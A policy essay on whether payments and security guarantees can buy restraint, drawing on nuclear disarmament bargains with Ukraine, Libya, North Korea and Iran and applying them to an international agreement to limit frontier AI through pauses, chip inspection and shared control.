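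Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its programme unchanged during the talks. At a minimum, it would later dilute its enriched uranium inside Iran, under IAEA supervision. To avoid having to trust each other too early, the two sides agreed that talks on uranium would start only after the United States had begun to lift its naval blockade, allow oil exports and release frozen funds. But the American concessions on oil would be easy to reverse. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) notes that the memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

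By 23 June the parties were arguing about the first payments. The United States was linking the release of frozen funds to further Iranian commitments, while Iran said some of the money had already been released, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July, so the promise not to attack had lasted about three weeks. Later that month Iran asked the Security Council to condemn an American missile strike on its Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *Iran urges UN Security Council to condemn US attack* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final agreement.

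### What Iran is asking for now

Iran's demands since then have combined money with security. In September the Iranian politician Mohsen Rezaei set seven conditions for new talks, including an end to the war on all fronts, the release of frozen funds and an end to the blockade, according to ANI's *Iran Sets Seven Conditions for Talks with US to End War* (2026). Two days later a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, said Iran had hardened its terms since the June deal collapsed, according to AFP's *Iran 'toughened' conditions for ending war after US deal collapse* (2026).

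By November the emphasis was on security. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wanted an agreement that would rule out further war, and insisted that Iran's enriched uranium stay in the country. Trump replied that Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept (Reuters, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*, 2026). On 5 December Araghchi said the June memorandum could serve as a basis for negotiation and repeated that Iran wanted conditions that would prevent another attack (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). In an interview published the next day, he said the United States could either meet the seven demands or first take steps to build confidence and then discuss them (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

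An American promise would not be enough, because Israel could attack without the United States. The Yeshiva World's *ISRAEL ATTACK GUARANTEE*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that Iran wants an explicit assurance that Israel will not attack it after a new agreement. In September Russia and China joined Iran in demanding guarantees against further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Iran, Russia, China Demand Guarantees Against Further Attacks on Iranian Nuclear Sites*, 2026). Russia or China could give Iran a full guarantee by promising to fight for it, but neither has entered the war.

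Meanwhile Iran is relying on its ability to close the Strait of Hormuz, which no nuclear agreement covers. An Iranian naval commander put traffic through the strait at five or six ships a day in early December, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war, a fall of about 95 per cent if he is right. Iran now offers to reopen the strait as part of a deal. It could close it again if the other side broke its word, but it would find it much harder to recover uranium it had sent abroad.

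### Did money fail, or did governments break their promises?

Most of these bargains are not evidence that money fails, because the payers didn't deliver as promised. Libya's rewards came slowly, the United States withdrew Iran's after 28 months, and the planned $300 billion was never paid. North Korea received oil for eight years but never got its reactors. Ukraine is the only case in which the payers largely kept their promises, and the economic part of that bargain worked, since the warheads left on time and have not returned.

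Whether these bargains succeeded also depends on whose aims count. A payer who cares only about removing weapons could regard both as successes, because Ukraine and Libya disarmed permanently and at a low price. But the bargains turned out badly for Ukraine, which was later invaded, and for Gaddafi, who was overthrown. Other governments have watched this happen and may now ask for more in return for disarming.

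A simple calculation shows why states might ask for something other than cash. Let M be what a state gains if the other side keeps the bargain, and L what it loses if the other side breaks it. Signing is worthwhile if the chance that the other side keeps its word is above L/(L + M). If M is 100 and L is 50, that chance must be above one in three. But a ruler who could lose office and life might put L at 500, and would need a chance above 83 per cent. Doubling the money lowers this threshold only to 71 per cent, and lowering it to 50 per cent would take five times the money.

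Money still matters somewhat in this calculation, which may be one reason Iran asks for its frozen funds as well as for security. A credible guarantee makes a broken promise less likely and limits the damage if one occurs.

Högklint blames the failures on faults in American and international policy, including bad faith, excessive demands and inconsistency between administrations. North Korea, for example, dealt with George W. Bush's talk of an "axis of evil", Barack Obama's "strategic patience", and then threats and summit meetings from Donald Trump. This is a fair description, but an agreement can't make future administrations more consistent. A recipient has to assume that it will face several future presidents, one of whom may dislike the deal.

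### Guarantees compared with weak assurances

Högklint draws the broader lesson from Ukraine that concrete guarantees are almost impossible to get and that nuclear weapons are the only sure protection. The first claim is too strong, since the United States has promised to defend dozens of allies. Neither Ukraine nor Libya had a guarantee of that kind, so their cases aren't evidence against such guarantees.

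The promise to Ukraine was plainly weak before it was broken, because the United States had refused in 1994 to accept any duty to intervene. The test of a guarantee is whether a third party has promised to fight. Negotiators can apply this test on the day they sign, which avoids the circular reasoning of calling a promise weak because somebody later broke it.

The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* observed after the seizure of Crimea that Russia had not attacked any NATO member. Estonia and Latvia, which were once part of the Soviet Union and border Russia, joined NATO in 2004. Georgia and Ukraine did not join, and Russia invaded them in 2008 and 2014. This is what we would expect if security guarantees deter attacks, but NATO membership may not explain the whole difference. Alliances may refuse to admit the states most likely to need defending, and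 Russia objected especially strongly to Ukraine and Georgia joining.

Weak assurances don't always fail. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their Soviet warheads in return for promises like those Ukraine received, and Russia has not invaded them. Belarus is a close Russian ally, so the promise has hardly been tested there. Assurances from a potential attacker seem to last as long as the attacker has no strong wish to break them, which is when the recipient needs them least.

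A state that asks for protection and is refused may develop a nuclear explosive itself, as India did. After China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, the Indian prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, asked the superpowers for security guarantees and told his chief nuclear scientist to shorten the time India would need to make an explosive. His successor, Indira Gandhi, also failed to get satisfactory guarantees, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Farago treats the refusal as one cause among several, along with American pressure on India during its 1971 war with Pakistan.

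### How far a few cases can support "usually"

Ukraine, North Korea, Libya and Iran are too few cases to show that bargains without a strong guarantee usually fail. Even if somebody had picked these four countries at random and all four bargains had clearly failed, the true failure rate could still be slightly below half. At a rate of 47 per cent, four bargains in a row would all fail about one time in twenty.

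The four bargains are also not a random sample. They are famous largely because they ended badly, while few people outside the region discuss Kazakhstan. They also influenced each other, since North Korea and Iran both cited Libya. None of the four included a third party's promise to defend the recipient, so comparing them can't show whether such a promise would have saved the bargain. North Korea had a 1961 defence treaty with China, but it was not part of the 1994 deal. Most of the evidence on guarantees comes from allied states.

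Ukraine asked for a security guarantee while it was already being offered fuel and aid, and Iran has kept asking for protection after an offer of $300 billion. Libya wanted security as well as trade. North Korea is the exception, because for a few years economic aid was the protection it needed most. These requests support the claim that threatened governments want something money doesn't provide. They are weaker evidence that no sum would have been enough, since the large sums were never paid.

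None of the four had a tested nuclear weapon under its own control when it made its bargain, so their terms can't show what a state would demand for giving up a working deterrent. South Africa is the only country to have given up bombs it had built and controlled itself, and nobody paid it to do so. Farago thinks President F. W. de Klerk wanted to keep the bombs out of untrustworthy hands as apartheid collapsed.

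## Which states could be paid to hold back on AI

Most countries have no frontier AI, just as Ukraine, North Korea, Libya and Iran had no usable nuclear weapons when they made their nuclear deals. The United States and China would have to limit something they already have. Other countries matter because they make the chips or host the data centres. Each group would give up something different under the same agreement.

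| Group | Examples | Main loss | What a payment could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | United States | Power, and a very large income | Almost nothing |
| Close rival | China | Power | Cover some lost income |
| Chip suppliers and data-centre hosts | Taiwan, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Income from sales and rents | Replace most of the loss |
| No frontier programme | Most countries | The cost of rules and monitoring | Cover the whole cost |

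### The leading state

Paying the United States to stop would be too expensive even if power were not at stake. Suppose AI would raise growth by one percentage point in an economy that now produces about $30 trillion a year. Giving that up would cost about $300 billion in the first year and more than $3 trillion a year by the tenth. The larger figure is about a sixth of China's current annual output.

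A short pause would cost much less. If the same growth arrived six months late, American output would be about half a percent lower than otherwise, or $150 billion a year. But a six-month pause would use up most of the American lead over China.

### How close China is

American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

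Tests in 2026 gave similar results. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then to be eight months behind the leading American models. The gap is smaller on narrow cybersecurity tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a British government finding that two recent Chinese models performed like leading American ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap on these tasks was six to ten months.

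In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at only about 3 per cent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). This may be consistent with the other estimates, because if the best scores rise by half a per cent a month, a model 3 per cent behind is six months behind. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released.

The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months, citing American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Chinese companies also have much less computing power. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

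Napoleon sold Louisiana cheaply because he expected to lose it anyway. A country seven months behind in AI has little reason to think its programme is doomed, though a growing shortage of chips could change that.

Even the income China would give up is hard to estimate. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and CAISI (2026) notes that its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. A fund could easily replace those sales, but in July 2026 investors valued the company at $65 billion, about 600 times its revenue, because they expected it to earn far more later. Accountants can estimate a mine's lost income from its past sales, but past sales are a poor guide to future income from a technology growing this fast.

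### Why AI is harder to divide than nuclear technology

Under the NPT, a country could give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations. If an AI agreement similarly let states keep the economic growth from AI and give up only the military power it brings, they would lose much less by holding back.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this would be difficult. It examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. For each one, it considers how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

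Five technologies had both problems: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. The only agreement governments reached on any of them was the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. In the late 1970s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to ban weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

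A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors who visit it learn little about the country's other military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no wider security concern.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems and call the challenge insurmountable. That seems too strong for a cap on all very large training runs, because inspectors would not need to tell a military model from a civilian one. They could check how many chips were running without reading any code. But the cap would take away economic benefits as well as military ones, so states would want more in return.

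Income from AI also helps to produce better AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors. Many people adopt the models, which leads to improvements that attract more users. Outside developers have built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Compensation for lost sales would not replace those developers.

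### Countries that make chips or host data centres

Chip suppliers mostly stand to lose income. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has never allowed it to sell those machines to China, and in 2023 restricted sales of some older models too. The United States obtained these restrictions through diplomatic pressure and its control over American parts in the machines, and no fund compensated the Dutch.

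A worldwide limit on AI would cost suppliers more, because they could not sell to other buyers instead. If a country's chip sales fell by $20 billion a year, while its factories saved $8 billion in costs and earned $5 billion by making other chips, it would lose $7 billion in income each year. That is more than the Multilateral Fund has budgeted in its history. Governments could pay that much, but only through a very different kind of fund.

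Taiwan is a partial exception. Many Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield", because other countries have a reason to protect the factories. If an agreement made those factories less important, Taiwan could lose some of its security as well as its sales.

Countries that host data centres have recently traded political commitments for chips. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, which agreed to remove Chinese equipment and accept security rules backed by both governments. In May 2025 the UAE promised to align its national security regulations with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. That November the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

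The Gulf states have plenty of money, so chips were a better inducement than cash. The published terms provided for safeguards and closer alignment with the United States but did not limit the models the buyers could train. The deals made both buyers more capable in AI. They are evidence that access to chips can secure cooperation from a state that wants to build more, which is easier than persuading it to build less.

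### Countries with no frontier programme

Most countries could join an agreement at little cost. A government might need $2 million for a register of large data centres, customs checks on chips and a few trained inspectors. This is an abatement cost. The Multilateral Fund has provided a similar amount, about $1.9 million on average, for each country's first plan to cut HFCs. Donors would benefit because developers could not escape the rules by moving there.

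Paying these countries to hold back is less like environmental funding if they want AI industries of their own. Developing countries want control over the technology as well as income from it, according to *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025). Past promises to share have also disappointed them. For example, they have supplied genetic material for pandemic research but usually haven't received access to the resulting products.

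Some of these states can bargain for more than the salaries of a few inspectors. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to India, which is OpenAI's second largest market and could ask for both frontier models and the means to develop them at home. Negotiators of a restraint agreement might have to refuse the second request.

Access to models may also be worth less than donors expect. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. A government that can get a good Chinese model free will not accept strict rules in return for a slightly better American one. Electricity, computing power and training would be more useful, since a free model does not provide them.

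### Sharing older knowledge in return for restraint

In the GovAI working paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a payment that might work with a closer rival. The leading state would share its older discoveries, and in return the state behind it would stop its own research. They tested the idea with a two-state model, which works as follows.

1. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states.
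2. If both states have a discovery, they split its benefit. If only the leader has it, the leader keeps the whole benefit.
3. After seeing the results, the leader can give some of its knowledge to the laggard.
4. At some point that neither can predict, a discovery produces "transformative AI". The state that gets there first gains in every later period, and the other loses.

Under the proposed deal, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return permanently to competing. The leader is sure to win, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents.

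The constant gap also gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. If the leader paid in cash, the laggard would stand still while the leader moved ahead. A Chinese programme that was seven months behind and stopped for a year would end up nineteen months behind. In the earlier example, A kept paying if B could rebuild within two periods but stopped if B needed three. A paused AI programme would likewise need longer and longer to catch up, which would weaken the leader's reason to keep paying. The laggard would expect this and start racing again while it could still catch up, so the leader would have less reason to pay in the first place.

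Stafford and Trager found that cash deals break down in this way when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far off. When discoveries are rare, cash can work, sometimes even where sharing knowledge does not. Letting the laggard use a model over the internet has the same weakness as cash, because using a model does not teach anyone how to build one.

Whether sharing prevents a race depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one numerical example, a deal holds only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning to prefer racing. If it is three behind, the leader expects to win anyway and stops sharing. A leader that shared too much could therefore start a race by narrowing the gap from two discoveries to one.

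Higher stakes can make agreement easier. In the same example, losing reduces a state's payoff by 4 each period. If it reduced the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader would never have enough reason to offer one.

The outcome also depends on the everyday benefits of AI. If they are small, a state that is far enough behind gives up without being paid, but if they are very large, both states race however wide the gap is. AI is already valuable enough that China seems unlikely to give up because it falls further behind. American policy is still closer to widening the gap than to holding it constant, since the United States restricts chips and its companies try to prevent distillation.

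Some of these deals hold even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research, because secret research costs money and could cause an accident that reveals it, while an honest laggard gets knowledge for free. But the model assumes that a laggard can restart at once, when its engineers may have moved to other work and its chips may be out of date. The laggard also has to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first. A government that expects the winner to dominate everyone else would sign only if it thought it would lose anyway.

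Stafford and Trager use the NPT as their historical example. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Other governments objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and from 1967 the superpowers added promises to share civilian technology. Scholars disagree about how far this was a real trade, partly because the United States also shared nuclear technology with countries that stayed outside the treaty.

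### Whether civilian nuclear help led to weapons

Sharing a technology may help the recipient build what it promised not to build. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk.

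The IAEA helps countries with nuclear technology as part of the NPT bargain. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that countries that received its help with producing or processing nuclear fuel since 1972 have been more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Some of them may have asked for this help because they already wanted a bomb, which would make the effect of the help look larger than it was.

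Other researchers are less worried. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. Miller (2017) argues that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, and counts 28 countries that had such a programme and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued one between 1954 and 2009, only five started an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor.

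Miller gives two reasons why nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons. The first is that they attract foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies, so a country that wants to build a bomb in secret may do better without an energy programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to build a bomb. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War stopped it. The second reason is that sanctions do more harm to a country with an energy programme, because it may depend on imported fuel. In 2017, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

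These findings can all be true because Fuhrmann counted every kind of civilian agreement, while Miller looked only at power reactors, which are easy to watch and need a steady supply of fuel. Training leaves a country with knowledge that no supplier can take back. For AI, this suggests that offering a published model or a lesson in how to build one is riskier than offering access that a supplier can cut off. Chips are in between, because they keep working for years after delivery but soon fall behind newer ones.

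The conditions on a sale also matter. From 1978 the United States required buyers of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. A chip deal could cover every large data centre in the buyer's country, whoever made the chips. But the more control a supplier keeps, the more the recipient must trust it, and a close rival is the state least likely to accept that dependence.

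### Whether abundance would satisfy everyone

In a 2018 talk, the engineer Eric Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argued that fighting over them would make little sense, because everyone could be far better off by cooperating. He called goals of this kind "Paretotopian", after Pareto improvements, the economists' term for changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off.

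For example, suppose two states each have wealth of 1 and regard every doubling of their wealth as an equal gain. If they race, each has a 50 per cent chance of taking all the new wealth that AI creates, and the loser keeps what it has. If AI doubles their combined wealth from 2 to 4, a state that races ends up with either 3 or 1, a gamble it values the same as a guaranteed 1.7. It would therefore need a guaranteed share of about 43 per cent of the total to stay out. If AI raises the total to 2,000, a state that races ends up with either 1,999 or 1, which it values the same as a guaranteed 45, so a guaranteed share of just over 2 per cent would be enough.

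This is the best argument that money could satisfy even a close rival. A leader could easily afford to give away 2 per cent, and would gain little by taking it back. But the leader would have to promise a percentage of output, because growth on that scale would make any fixed sum trivial.

The argument also depends on the share being safe. In this example, the loser of the race keeps its wealth partly because it still has its own AI systems for defence. Suppose a state that gave up those systems could lose 99 per cent of what it has today if the leader turned against it. It would then accept a tenth of the new wealth only if it were at least 85 per cent sure of keeping that share. Offering half instead of a tenth would lower the threshold only to 73 per cent.

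Some things that states compete for, such as control of Taiwan, would also stay scarce even if AI made China and the United States a thousand times richer.

Even a generous leader might have a reason to break its promise, because the recipient could spend the money on a new AI programme. In the example, a tenth of the new wealth is 200 times what the recipient has today, which would easily pay for one. A leader that feared this could try to control how the recipient spent the money, or stop sending it.

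## What could serve as a security guarantee in an AI agreement

The country leading in AI might stop sharing the wealth from it if it worried about how its rival would spend the money, so the rival would want protection as well as payment. Smaller states get protection from a stronger ally, but no third country is strong enough to defend the United States or China against the other. The two could instead both hold back from developing the technology, the one that went ahead could bind itself not to harm the other, or they could control the technology jointly.

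### What both rivals gain by pausing together

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower, that each decide whether to pause work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of that control, so surviving is worth 3 to it. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

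| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It races in secret and the other never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
| It pauses while the other races | 20% | 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing. The lower risk of catastrophe accounts for 0.9 of this (a 30-percentage-point reduction multiplied by a value of 3), and the money saved on development accounts for the other 0.6. No cash changes hands, because neither country loses power relative to the other and so neither has a loss to compensate.

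But a country does even better by racing in secret while its rival waits. Inspectors have to expose a secret programme early enough for the rival to restart, which cuts the cheat's payoff to 1.0. If they have a 32 per cent chance of succeeding, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. A government that cheated anyway would still avoid being exposed in time about two times in three. And if each side expects the other to cheat, both will race despite the agreement.

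### Why the bargain weakens as computing power grows

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first it makes 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have up to 12 months to notice a secret programme and respond.

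The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months after one year of the pause and in 5.74 months after two, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

When inspectors have less time, they have to inspect more intensively, which costs more. At the start, enough inspection to deter cheating costs each country 0.86, less than its gain of 1.5 from cooperating. After two years it would cost 1.80, so both countries would do better to race. In the main example, cooperation holds until month 18.9, but changing the assumptions shifts that date a lot.

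| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also check that the follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

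These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The cost of inspection is also assumed, and it leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

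The trend is more reliable than the dates. As long as the two countries keep adding chips while their AI models don't improve, a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. In this model, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months if they also stopped adding chips, but they would then give up some civilian uses of AI too, since the same chips serve customers.

The pause also depends on how dangerous a race would be. If racing added no danger, each country's gain would fall to 0.6, and by Gan's formula inspectors would need more than four years to expose a cheat at a price both countries would accept. Too much danger also weakens the pause. When Gan simulates an 80 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race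 less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months, but cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

Payments could help a little when the rivals are unequal. If the leader expects 60 per cent of the control after a race, the follower gains less from pausing, and cooperation ends at month 2.9. Gan doesn't consider payments, but by the same formulas, cooperation would last until about month 11 if the leader paid the follower 0.12 for as long as both kept the pause. This payment covers a small difference in what the two gain from pausing, so it is much cheaper than paying the follower to fall behind.

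### Which side would refuse

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interests. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it builds. A state that pauses avoids this risk but moves more slowly, so a state with a large lead is still likely to win if both pause.

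The result depends mostly on how bad losing control would be. The table expresses that harm as a multiple of the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 is twice as bad as winning safely is good. Beyond their formulas, I assumed only that the winner takes everything and that there is fairly little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

| Chance that the leader wins if both do the same | Both race | In between | Both pause |
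|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal rivals) | Harm below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: each pauses only if it trusts the other to | Harm above 8.9 |
| 90% (large lead) | Harm below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7: the leader pauses and the laggard races | Harm above 3.7 |

When one side has a large lead, the laggard is the obstacle to an agreement. It expects to lose if both sides pause, and it has a chance to overtake if the leader is cautious.

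In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the leader to be the side reluctant to sign an agreement. In their model, an agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning a race is worth 1.5. A race ends in catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, and the loser gets nothing. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe expects 1.08 from racing, so it refuses to sign. The laggard expects only 0.27 from a race, so it could offer the leader a concession worth a little over 0.08 and still be much better off than in a race.

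The lagging state would pay the leading one, the reverse of most benefit-sharing proposals. The payment could be cash or better terms of trade. But the model probably overstates how much the lagging state would offer, because it treats losing to a rival as just as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI.

The two models differ on who would refuse because they describe different agreements. The laggard would refuse Roussel and colleagues' pause because it keeps the leader in front, while the leader would refuse Aarne and Petrie's agreement because it would lose its advantage once the two were on an equal footing.

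Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 US executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several governments had founded by 2024. This is better evidence about experts and the public than about governments today, since the current US administration favours lighter regulation.

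### Promises by a state that goes ahead

If there is no pause, the leader could try to convince its rival that it will not use AI to destroy or dominate it. States usually do this by making a sacrifice that an aggressor would not make, such as pulling tanks back from a border. Patell and Guest explain why this works badly when a state may soon become far more powerful.

In the earlier example, an aggressor lost 20 by pulling back its tanks and gained only 10 from reassuring its rival. But an aggressor that expects AI to let it dominate its rival would gain far more from keeping the peace until its systems are ready. If that gain is 200, it will pull back its tanks just as a peaceful state would, and the rival can't use the withdrawal to tell the two apart. A later government may also have different aims.

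Patell and Guest therefore look for steps that would make a country unable to harm a rival later, or make it lose something valuable if it did. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely to train and run models, but if the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. A cash deposit must be returned at some point, and the depositor is then free to attack, but the chips could stay abroad indefinitely because they remain useful there.

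This scheme has several weaknesses. Nobody knows how many chips it would take to deter an aggressive government, and the number might be too large for any government to accept. A United States with powerful AI might also retake the chips by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. If the chips are worth 80 and the host has a 50 per cent chance of destroying them in time, the expected loss is 40, which won't deter an attack worth 100. Hosting the chips in China would reassure Beijing most but be least acceptable to Washington, while a host that depends on American protection might not dare to destroy them.

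In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler described another proposal, the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to check that the restriction works, that nobody can remove it and that the owner has no large stock of ordinary weapons. The weapon would also have to detect attacks reliably, even though its owner might want to fake one and an enemy to hide one. A simpler restriction would stop a weapon from working inside a rival's territory, since the weapon would only have to detect its own location.

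Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and far outside normal policy. They also suggest more modest steps, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. None would fully reassure a government certain of American dominance and hostility. But a rival that expects to catch up in a few years might need reassurance only until then.

Aarne and Petrie expect rivals to disagree about what kind of promise is enough. A leader would much rather promise to respect other states' security than give up its lead. A state falling behind would prefer a guarantee that the balance of power will stay roughly as it is. It has reason to insist on that guarantee early, while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain.

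### Votes and ownership in a joint project

Rivals could instead build advanced AI together. Each might own part of the project, vote on what it does, or both. Ownership mainly brings income, so it has the same weakness as any promised payment.

Votes in a joint project give a country power only if the other side can't ignore them. If the United States had 60 per cent of the votes and China 40 per cent, China would lose every dispute between them under majority rule. China would need a veto to have an equal say, but then either country could halt the project.

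No court could enforce those votes against the country where the data centres stand. Its government could send in soldiers, expel the foreign staff and carry on alone.

Aarne and Petrie suggest using the chips to enforce the votes. Each AI chip would contain a secure processor that blocks work the partners have not agreed to allow. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all the partners, or from a large majority. If a government seized the building, the chips would still follow the old rules.

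In a simpler version, each side could disable much of the other's computing power by refusing to renew its operating licences. The aim would be to give a state that was falling behind a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology. This veto might apply only to chips used for research, to avoid shutting down ordinary services.

The partners would have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that each side design its own security processor and that every chip contain both, so that neither side could exploit a hidden flaw in its own design. But if one country found a flaw in the whole system, it could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. Older chips without the controls would be another loophole. A country able to make its own chips could also leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones, though this would take time and give the others a chance to react.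 Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

### What Plan A and the MIRI draft offer

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count the chips, and AI research becomes open.

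Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. These are abatement costs, and rich governments could easily pay them.

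The main benefit of Plan A for both the United States and China is security. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each side take its time over safety without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. China would also gain access to American research.

A five-year pause is much longer than any that holds in Gan's examples. Open research would also narrow the gap between the two countries, which makes a pause harder to maintain. In Gan's example of two equal countries, where a secret lead of 12 months would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. Plan A would therefore need cheaper inspection or a faster response than Gan assumes. The low cost estimates suggest cheaper inspection may be possible, but nobody has tried it on this scale.

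The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if built with current methods, proposes a longer and stricter halt. Its draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025) could last for decades. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many. The agreement would also ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025.

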